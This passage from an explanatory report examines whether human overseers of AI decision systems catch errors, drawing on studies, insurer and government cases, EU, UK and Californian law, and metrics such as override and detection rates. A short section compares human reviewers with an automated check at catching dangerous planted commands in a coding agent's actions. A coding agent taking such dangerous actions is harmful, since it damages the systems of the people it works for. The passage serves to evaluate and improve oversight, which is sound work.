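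Larger surveys of workers have asked related questions, but not whether workers feel able to challenge AI. Gallup and its partners asked more than 18,000 working Americans how much say they had in the adoption of new technology. Only 37% said they had some influence or a lot, while 71% thought they and their colleagues should have that much. But a worker who had no say in adopting a system may still be free to reject its outputs, and one who helped choose it may be reluctant to admit that it makes mistakes. In Henley Business School's *AI attitudes* (2026), a survey of 2,900 full-time workers in Britain, 28% worried about AI errors and being able to identify them. This finding concerns workers' ability to spot errors, so it doesn't show whether they are afraid to object.

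Neither survey asked whether people would object to an output they believed was wrong, or what they thought would happen if they did. A better survey would describe a specific situation, such as an alert that contradicts what a nurse can see, and ask separately about permission, controls, likely penalties and confidence.

### People can feel free to reject advice and still accept it

Removing the fear of punishment would not by itself make people good at choosing which outputs to reject. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors through a paid online panel. Participants read 21 short descriptions of imaginary patients, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the advice. They also rated how much they trusted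 it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong.

On a combined scale from 1 to 7, participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones. They rejected 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, a detection rate of 50%, and 112 of the 680 correct ones, a false override rate of 16%. Participants with a time limit left 50 decisions blank, which the researchers counted as rejections. Without these blanks, the rates are 48% and 13%.

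Participants had permission to reject the AI's recommendations, a button for doing so, and no manager watching. They gained ten points for rejecting a wrong recommendation and lost ten for accepting one. Fear of reprisal therefore can't explain why they accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

It may seem that people ignored their own doubts, but the averages don't establish that. Suppose a participant recognises 40% of the errors, lowers the rating by two points each time and always rejects the advice. The other 60% look like correct advice, so the participant gives them normal ratings and rejects 16% of them, as with advice that really is correct. The average rating for wrong advice is then 0.8 points lower, and the share rejected is

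0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16 ≈ 50%

These are almost exactly the published results, even though this participant never accepts advice they distrust. Choudhury and colleagues also caution that their results do not show that people recognised errors before accepting them. Any participants who distrusted advice but accepted it anyway would need to become more willing to act on their doubts, while those who saw nothing wrong would need better information or more skill.

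The study is limited because the researchers did not verify participants' credentials, its AI was wrong more than half the time, which is unrealistic, and nurses do not normally choose diagnoses. Still, it suggests that general questions about trust are a poor guide to behaviour. Participants' trust in AI before the experiment had no clear relation to their trust in particular recommendations after the researchers accounted for factors such as how much participants wanted to use AI.

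An employer's interests can also influence people who are free to decide. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. Someone like this might truthfully tell a survey that they feel free to override an AI, but still accept its unfair outputs because they suit the employer.

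### What overseers say they need

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had people check an AI's work and asked them just afterwards what would help them do it. In four workshops, 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience checked the points an AI had given students' test answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They could not finish this way, and found it frustrating because it saved no work.

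The groups wanted to know what their role was, to understand what the AI was good and bad at, to feel that their work made a difference, and to talk to other overseers. Their role was unclear because the task didn't specify whether they should regrade every test or look for patterns of error. Several asked to see how confident the AI was, so that they could start where their help was most needed. Two groups left out an accept-or-reject button for each test because they thought it would lead them to go back to grading everything.

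Some participants felt useless, lazy or bored. One checked answers the AI had given full marks, because that seemed the most efficient way to find mistakes, but felt guilty about taking points away and said, "I screwed them up." Another looked for students the AI had marked too harshly and found this more satisfying. If overseers generally feel this way, they will correct more errors that harm students than errors that help them. A survey only about fear of management would miss this discomfort, which came from the effect an override would have on the student.

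The participants were mostly students and doctoral researchers, and their decisions had no real consequences. They could describe what made the task confusing or dull but had no reason to mention a hostile manager or a productivity target. The features they requested are a useful starting point for designing software, but the researchers did not test whether those features would help people catch more errors.

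### How people lose authority in practice

NaviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. They drew on internal documents and former employees, who said that staff risked discipline or dismissal if they departed from the algorithm.

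A target of this kind leaves case managers very little room to disagree with the predictions. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, and the target applies to the total. The total is 1,000 predicted days, with an allowance of ten, so one patient who needs ten extra days uses all of it. The case manager may still argue for a longer stay, but will have to answer for missing the target.

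UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families have sued, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue without ruling on whether the allegations are true. If the reported targets are accurate, the company's reply doesn't settle the matter, because staff who must follow a guide to within 1% have little room to decide otherwise.

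At Cigna, another American insurer, the difficulty was how little time doctors spent on each claim. A computer system compared each claim with a list of approved tests and treatments for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off on denying the claims that did not match. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that reviewers could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

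Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures, and that patients had already received the treatment by the time of the review. That limits the harm of a wrong denial, since the patient may be left with a bill but has not gone without care. Still, an average of 1.2 seconds is too little time to judge a claim. A few claims may have received careful reviews, but most can't have received any real scrutiny. The doctors had the formal right to reject a denial, but the process gave them almost no opportunity to find a reason to do so, so we don't know whether any of them were afraid to use that right.

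The teachers who advised on Britain's exam grades in 2020, for example, could object but not change anything. Exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise grades. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, the algorithm then assigned grades from the ranking and the school's past results, ignoring the predicted grades. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that disadvantaged students were affected most.

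Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it but, according to the EDPS, met with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement. Within days of the A-level results, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers'. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told a parliamentary committee that ministers had chosen to cancel exams when the regulator would have preferred to hold them with social distancing. He also said that, with hindsight, the policy was unlikely ever to have succeeded. Better statistical advice might not have saved the scheme.

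In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could stop individual debt notices but not the method that produced them. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The government could then demand that they repay benefits they had been entitled to.

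Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on the debts, warned senior officials in 2017 that the department was charging people money they did not owe. Officials defended averaging as a long-standing practice, and the scheme continued until the government conceded in court in 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

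Taylor evidently felt able to speak up, and by Edmondson's definition she took an interpersonal risk. Her warnings changed nothing because nobody with authority over the method acted on them. If Robodebt staff had been asked in a survey only whether they could raise concerns, she might have answered yes. The survey would also need to ask what happened after they last raised one.

Journalists and public inquiries investigate organisations when something seems to have gone wrong, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common the problem is. Workplaces where people do override faulty outputs, as the call workers in Allegheny County did, seldom become news. The cases are stronger evidence about how overseers lose authority. In each one, the organisation could point to a person who was formally involved, but a target, a shortage of time or a lack of power over the method made that involvement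 much less useful than it looked.

### When agreeing is the safer choice

An overseer may also accept an output because a mistake attracts less blame if they agreed with the AI than if they disagreed with it. Researchers at Brown University tested this by asking 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases where a radiologist had missed something serious on a scan. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the results for radiologists who had disagreed with an AI, and AZmed, which sells radiology AI, gives the figures for comparison.

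| What the radiologist missed | AI had also missed it | AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% of jurors found the radiologist liable | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in both columns. Disagreeing with the AI raised the risk of losing the case by 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 points for the cancer. Jurors could reasonably think that a doctor who ignored a warning was more careless than one who received none, but they see only the cases in which the warning was right.

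The share of jurors who blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms. The share of false alarms can be much higher. For example, if 1% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, then out of 10,000 scans it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495. That makes 84% of its warnings false. A radiologist would be right to dismiss most of them, but a court will hear only about a dismissal that turned out badly.

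This kind of blame encourages doctors to accept the AI's warnings, rather than to agree with it in general. If a radiologist investigates something the AI marked as normal, the usual harm is an unnecessary scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors protect themselves by ordering more tests than patients need. The pressure would therefore raise the number of false alarms that doctors pursue more than it would lower the false override rate for all-clear results.

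People who read a short description and give a verdict alone may not behave like a real jury, which hears expert witnesses and deliberates. The participants were also members of the public, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), so the experiment can't show whether radiologists change their decisions because of such verdicts. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that in a later study from the same group, also with mock jurors, the way the radiologist worked with the AI affected how the jurors assigned blame. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's risk, if the doctor can find the time.

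Doctors can also take the blame for following a wrong output. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because the doctor appeared to be in control. It also describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A doctor's right to override can thus protect the developer, even if the doctor had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

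Liz Ortega, a California legislator, says health workers are in a "double bind" because they risk blame if they follow a wrong output and retaliation if they override it. Her bill would have barred employers from retaliating against health workers solely for overriding AI, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports. California's hospital association had objected that the bill would shield a clinician whose override harmed a patient.

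That objection has some force, because people who face no consequences for a careless override have less reason to be careful. But the pressure to agree comes from penalizing wrong overrides more than wrong acceptances, not from accountability itself. A hospital that investigated both errors equally seriously would still hold its staff responsible, and they would have less reason to go along with an output they believed was wrong.

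## What the law requires and what records would show that oversight works

Protecting people from retaliation when they override an AI system would remove one obstacle to oversight. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring organisations to give overseers the knowledge, training and controls they need. But it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

### What the AI Act asks for

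The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Article 14, whose current text the European Commission publishes, mainly concerns providers. They have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

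- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The provider can build these safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd with a watch list, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

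Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas makes or helps make a decision about them.

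Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Article 12 requires systems to be able to log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't explicitly list overrides among them. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the names of the people who verified a match. A hiring tool could therefore log every recommendation without recording whether the recruiter followed it, although a regulator might consider such a log inadequate for monitoring.

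None of these articles sets an override rate or a minimum detection rate. Leaving out an override rate is sensible, because the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong. The Act clearly covers two of the four things an overseer needs in order to object, permission and a working control, and its training requirement should help with a third, confidence. It is weakest on the fourth, freedom from the fear of being penalised, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions.

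### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the first two dates in the table.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
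|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rules apply to other older systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company could put a hiring tool into service in November 2027 and never have to meet these requirements, as long as the tool's design doesn't change significantly.

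The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26, but it weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, potentially including Article 14, for products already covered by safety laws that offer at least equal protection.

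Detailed guidance on oversight is still to come. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts make clear that involving a person does not take a system out of that category.

### When a score counts as the decision

Involving a person can matter much more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations can make such decisions with the person's explicit consent, where a contract requires it, or where the law authorises it. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person at the end of the process. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers'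 chambers Cloisters, calls this a long-standing concern.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. After a lender received SCHUFA's information and refused OQ a loan, OQ asked the agency to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the facts. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because any harm came from the lender's independent choice.

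The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to. The Court left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

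A very low override rate could therefore be evidence that a score counts as the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The overall override rate can thus be the wrong figure to use. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 scores, of which 200 are too low for a loan. Its staff turn down 76 applicants with good scores and lend to four with poor ones. They have overridden 8% of the scores, but they have refused 98% of the applicants with poor scores.

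The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and agreement alone doesn't prove reliance, as the Dane County trial showed. A bank whose staff examine each application and usually reach the same answer as the score has a better case that it doesn't rely strongly on the score than one whose staff only look at the number, but it would need records of those examinations. The score's accuracy would not settle the question, since a lender can rely just as strongly on an accurate score as on an inaccurate one.

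The European Commission has separately proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped the change to that article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### The British and Californian tests

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify.

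California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using it for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. Technology falls outside this category if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

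Several cases described earlier would fail at least one of these conditions if the test applied to them. Basque judges and police officers who lacked training in a risk score would struggle to meet the first. Cigna's doctors could hardly have reviewed other information in an average of 1.2 seconds. The Polish advisers whose managers banned overrides had no authority to change anything.

A reviewer who never overrides an output could still pass California's test, because she might read every file carefully and agree each time. The British test is more open, so a court could give weight to a long record of agreement, but nobody can say in advance how much. In 2017, Durham police in England introduced HART, a tool to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The frequency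 of agreement alone would not show whether they used meaningful judgement.

### What the decision log can show

Organisations can start preparing for these laws by writing down who is responsible for what. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what should make them intervene, where they can take a problem and what happened when the system went wrong. This exercise can expose weaknesses before anyone takes measurements. When Gaube and colleagues tried it on a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the checking to the other.

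But an organisation can have all of these documents even if its reviewers approve AI outputs out of habit. To find out what reviewers actually do, it has to examine their decisions. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides and look for patterns of disagreement.

One useful pattern is the override rate at different levels of the model's confidence. People who can recognise errors should override more often where the model is more often wrong. The earlier formula for the override rate, in which p is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the detection rate and f the false override rate, can be rewritten as

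r = f + p(h − f)

If h and f each stay constant across confidence levels, r rises linearly with p, with slope h − f. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overrides 5% of correct outputs would override about 6% of outputs when 2% are wrong, and about 22% when 30% are wrong. For a reviewer who overrides at random, the slope is zero.

The calculation can be badly misleading if reviewers see the confidence score, because they can then override more of the low-confidence outputs without examining any of them, and the slope will still look excellent. High-confidence errors also need separate attention because reviewers have the least warning of them.

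Comparing reviewers can show whether one person overrides far more or less often than others. This works best if the organisation assigns cases at random, since differences between patients explained much of the variation between doctors at Sanford. Override rates also vary by chance. A reviewer who overrides 5% of outputs in the long run would average ten overrides per batch of 200, but anything from four to 16 in a single batch would be unremarkable.

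Records of how long people spend on each decision can show that they were too quick to have reviewed it properly. Longer times don't prove that a proper review took place, because a reviewer may leave a file open during lunch or look at it without taking it in. To find out how long a proper review takes, the organisation can time competent people as they carefully review a sample. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The organisation can spot some problems before launch. If a proper review takes eight minutes, a reviewer who receives 100 cases a day would need more than 13 hours to review them all.

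Written reasons are most useful when several people give the same specific one. If five caseworkers in a month note that the model's output didn't reflect a recent job loss, the model probably has a fault. Written reasons are poor evidence that an individual thought independently, as the default reasons in Birmingham and the borrowed arguments in the farming trial showed. Asking reviewers to name a fact about the case that the output missed would give a reader something to check.

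### Testing whether people override the right outputs

Seeded errors measure the detection rate directly, if there are enough to give a reliable figure. An organisation should vary the errors, because people may notice some kinds and miss others. In Allegheny County, for example, workers had more difficulty with scores that were too high than with scores that were too low, and a test containing only low scores would not have shown this.

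The EDPS also recommends using simulated anomalies to keep people alert, with immediate feedback on what they missed. This may well improve their performance, but it is another reason detection may fall if the simulated anomalies stop.

Blind second reviews can show how many overrides were right, but that figure alone can make a reviewer who rarely intervenes look more accurate than they are. For example, a reviewer who overrides one blatant error and misses 50 others has a perfect record on overrides.

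The EDPS suggests checking a larger share of cases where the risk is high or the model is unsure. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the organisation has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates an overall error rate. If it checks one in five risky cases and one in 100 of the others, each error found in a risky case counts as five and each error found in the others counts as 100. If the risky cases contain more errors, skipping this correction would make the system look worse than it is. Checking a sample after the event also comes too late for some of the people affected.

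### What happens when people object

Reviewers can correct individual outputs for years without anyone fixing the system that produces them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers look for patterns and change the system. They also describe a compliance role for people who enforce legal and contractual duties. Records of escalations show whether information passes between these groups. Useful records include what the person reported, how long they waited for an answer and whether anything changed.

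The number of escalations is hard to interpret without those details. A department with none may have an excellent system, or its staff may have learned that nobody replies. A rise in reports may mean that people feel safer making them, as Edmondson found with medication errors. An organisation could test the escalation route by planting several similar errors and checking whether anyone reports the pattern to the people who maintain the model.

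An auditor can survey staff anonymously about whether managers have discouraged overrides and what happened to the last person who objected. People may not trust the promise of anonymity, especially in a team of six. For the question about managers, the auditor can have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads, and answer truthfully on tails. A "yes" then doesn't show that the person was discouraged, because the coin may have produced it. If 60% of people say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have been discouraged from overriding. The method needs a large workforce, because even with 400 replies the margin of error is about ten points either way. In smaller organisations, an auditor may learn more by reading performance targets and talking to former staff.

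Appeals bring in the person affected, who often has information that neither the model nor the reviewer had. When an appeal overturns a refusal that a reviewer had approved, it reveals an error that both the model and the reviewer missed. But people appeal only if they know about the decision, think it is wrong and have the energy to fight it. Those who wrongly received a benefit have no reason to complain. If 3% of refused applicants appeal and 40% of them win, at least 1.2% of refusals were wrong. The true share could be much higher, though it is unlikely to be as high as 40%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The success rate also depends on whether the person hearing the appeal looks at the case afresh or starts from the model's answer.

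### A housing office with a healthy override rate

In a hypothetical city housing office, a model recommends whether to grant rent support, and 20 caseworkers make the decisions. They handle 10,000 recommendations in three months. Tests before launch showed that the model is wrong 6% of the time, so about 600 of these recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers override 600. The director is pleased that the override rate matches the model's error rate.

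The breakdown by confidence looks even better. The model marks 2,000 recommendations as low-confidence. Of these, 20% are wrong, and caseworkers override 20%. Of the other 8,000, 2.5% are wrong, and caseworkers override 2.5%. With these figures, the formula above implies that caseworkers catch every error and never override a correct recommendation.

Over the same period, the office inserts 200 wrong recommendations into the caseworkers' queue and leaves them out of its other figures. They have the same mix of high and low confidence as the model's real errors. Caseworkers catch 34 of them, or 17%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. A panel re-examines 120 of the real overrides without seeing the earlier answers and finds that only 20 were right.

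If those results hold for all the decisions, caseworkers corrected about 100 of the 600 wrong recommendations and wrongly overrode about 500 correct ones. The office would then have made about 1,000 wrong decisions, compared with 600 if it had followed the model every time.

The other records help to explain what went wrong.

| Record | Result | First impression | What the office learns |
|---|---|---|---|
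| Override rate by caseworker | Everyone is between 5% and 7% | Staff apply consistent standards | Supervisors question anyone far from 6% |
| Time per case | Average of eight minutes, median of 70 seconds | Staff take the eight minutes a proper review needs | A few files left open for hours raise the average |
| Reasons for overrides | Four in five say "low confidence" | Staff concentrate on doubtful cases | Most reasons contain no fact about the applicant |
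| Escalations | Three, all about software crashes | The model has no serious faults | Nobody has reported a pattern in its errors |
| Anonymous survey | 12 of 17 replies mention pressure to stay near 6% | A few staff dislike their targets | The override rate has become a quota |
| Appeals | 90 of 3,000 refused applicants appeal, and 36 win | Hardly any refusals are wrong | Most wrong decisions never reach an appeal |

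The similarity between caseworkers should have attracted attention earlier. With 500 cases each, chance alone would normally put about six of the 20 outside the 5% to 7% range, even if they all worked the same way. Caseworkers had been meeting their target by picking some of the cases that the screen marked as doubtful.

The office could drop the target, give caseworkers more time and hide the confidence label until they have formed a view. It would then have to repeat the test, because none of these changes is certain to work. Even a large improvement might achieve less than the director hopes. If caseworkers caught 60% of errors and overrode only 3% of correct recommendations, they would leave 240 errors and add 282. The total of 522 would be only slightly lower than the model's 600.

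### How measuring oversight can damage it

The housing office's quota was easy to meet without improving any decisions. A minimum override rate has the same weakness wherever people can choose which outputs to change. They will tend to pick the ones that take the least effort, or make a trivial change that counts as an override. A minimum reviewing time has a similar flaw, since a person can open a file and wait.

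Requiring a written reason only from people who disagree with the model makes agreement the easier option. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes two minutes of typing, a reviewer with a mild doubt will often accept. The organisation still needs to know why people override, but it could offer a short list of reasons with room for an optional comment. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether the reviewer accepted or overrode the output.

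Seeded errors carry more serious risks in live care, where a doctor may give the wrong treatment if a tester changes the output for a real patient and the safeguard fails. Adding an old scan with a known diagnosis to a radiologist's list, and removing it as soon as the radiologist answers, is safer. The test case takes some of the radiologist's time but can't lead to treatment, as long as the software keeps it out of patients' records and stops any order based on it. In an emergency department, even a fictional case can do harm if it draws staff away from a real patient, so simulations are a better choice there.

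Staff should know that testing takes place, but not when. A hospital would also need someone outside the clinical team who can identify every test case and stop the programme immediately. Without these rules, doctors might start to suspect that real warnings are tests.

The logs needed to study oversight also record how individual employees work. A manager could use them to see who is slow, who disagrees with the model most and who missed a planted error on a bad day. Overseers who expect managers to judge them on such figures may speed up, as the Kaiser nurse did by cutting a call short, or stop objecting.

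An employer can reduce this risk by reporting results for teams and giving individual scores only to the person concerned and a trainer. It can also delete personal details once the law allows. But team averages can hide somebody who misses almost everything. If individual scores have consequences, staff need to be able to see and dispute them, and the scores have to be based on enough cases to be reliable. The EDPS advises organisations to investigate why a system let an error through before blaming the person who missed it.

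### What deployers publish now

Deployers publish very little of this information. British government departments publish standard descriptions of many of their algorithmic tools, which cover how staff use the tools, what training staff get and how people can appeal. These help outsiders understand what is supposed to happen, but the standard doesn't call for override or detection rates. The AI Act will require deployers that use biometric identification on recorded material to report annually, but the reports go to regulators, and Article 26 doesn't require them to show how well people check the matches.

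Most published override rates, including those for VioGén and RisCanvi, come from outside audits, interviews or academic research. Hospital researchers have published much better data, but usually for one kind of alert at one organisation. Anthropic has published both an approval rate and a detection rate for planted commands, but the approval rate came from customers and the detection rate from paid testers.

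The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish test results for their human oversight and explain whether the oversight is genuine or symbolic. A useful report would give the number of outputs people reviewed, the detection and false override rates with margins of error, and what the organisation changed as a result. Publishing the override rate alone could do more harm than good, because it would encourage organisations to target a figure that looks respectable.

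## How much authority people should have, and which people

An organisation that knows how often its overseers catch errors still has to decide whether their reviews are worthwhile. That depends on how much harm a wrong output or a wrong override causes, and on what each review costs.

### What a review is worth

Let C be the harm from a wrong output that nobody stops, D the harm from overriding a correct one, and k the cost of one review. As before, p is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the detection rate and f the false override rate. On average, reviewing an output pays if

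phC > (1 − p)fD + k

The left side is the harm that the review prevents. The right side is the harm it causes through wrong overrides, plus its cost.

Suppose one in 500 of a coding agent's actions is dangerous (p = 0.2%) and would do $10,000 of damage, while blocking a safe action wastes $2 of the developer's time. The table compares a human reviewer with an automated check. The detection rates come from Anthropic's test with planted commands, and the check's false override rate comes from the company's test on its employees' agents. The other figures are invented.

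| | Human reviewer | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 13.6% | 89% |
| False override rate | 1% | 0.4% |
| Cost of a review | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Harm prevented per action | $2.72 | $17.80 |
| Harm from wrong overrides per action | $0.02 | $0.01 |
| Net value per action | $2.20 | $17.78 |

The human reviewer is clearly better than no review, but a company that chose the reviewer for that reason alone would lose more than $15 per action compared with using the check. It therefore needs to compare each form of review with the best alternative as well as with no review.

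One alternative is to use both the check and a person. The testers caught only six of the 1,053 planted commands that the check had missed, so adding a person would prevent about 11 cents of harm per action and cost about 52 cents. It would save money only if a dangerous action did more than about $46,000 of damage. A dangerous change to a company's live systems could easily do that much, which fits Anthropic's advice that people should review such changes themselves.

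The rule treats h as fixed, but people may look more carefully when they have less to review, so cutting the number of reviews could make each one more valuable.

The result also depends on whose harm goes into C. A benefits office, for example, has to include the harm to the applicant. If it counted only its own costs, it might put the harm of a wrong refusal at zero, or even count it as a saving, and conclude that it should never pay anyone to look for wrong refusals.

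### Deciding case by case

An organisation can use *learning to defer*, in which a program decides for each case whether to answer or hand over to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the method. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes the program's two parts: a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or defer to the expert. Developers train the program on past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer. The training balances reducing errors against limiting human involvement, according to *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025).

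If the AI has a chance a of being right about a case and the expert a chance e, and a wrong decision does harm L, handing the case over pays if

(e − a)L > k

If a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a mistake costs $100, the reading is worth its cost only if the radiologist is more than ten percentage points more accurate than the AI on that case. If a mistake costs $10,000, the threshold falls to a tenth of a percentage point.

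Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, worked out such an assignment from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when both were compared with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

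Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions helped when they gave high confidence that a condition was absent and hurt when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, improved the radiologists' accuracy, so they had useful information to add.

The researchers found that the radiologists made two mistakes when using the AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated them as independent evidence even though both they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before the X-ray, and the doctor and the AI each raise that to 70% after seeing the same shadow. A doctor who treats the two estimates as independent will arrive at 84%, when the right answer may still be 70%.

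Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case for one finding, hazy areas in the lung, assuming a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. As that cost rises, the share that should go to a radiologist grows to about half, and in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The assignment with the fewest costly mistakes would also save about $4.90 per patient over having a radiologist read every case.

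This result depends on how radiologists use AI now. If they combined its predictions correctly with their own information, many more cases would go to a doctor with AI support, so better training could change the best assignment. The calculation also covers one finding at a time, and doctors might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult ones.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tried such an assignment in a later experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked people recruited online to judge whether statements were true or false, and compared several ways of dividing the work between people and an AI.

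| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | About 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its assessment | 74.9% |

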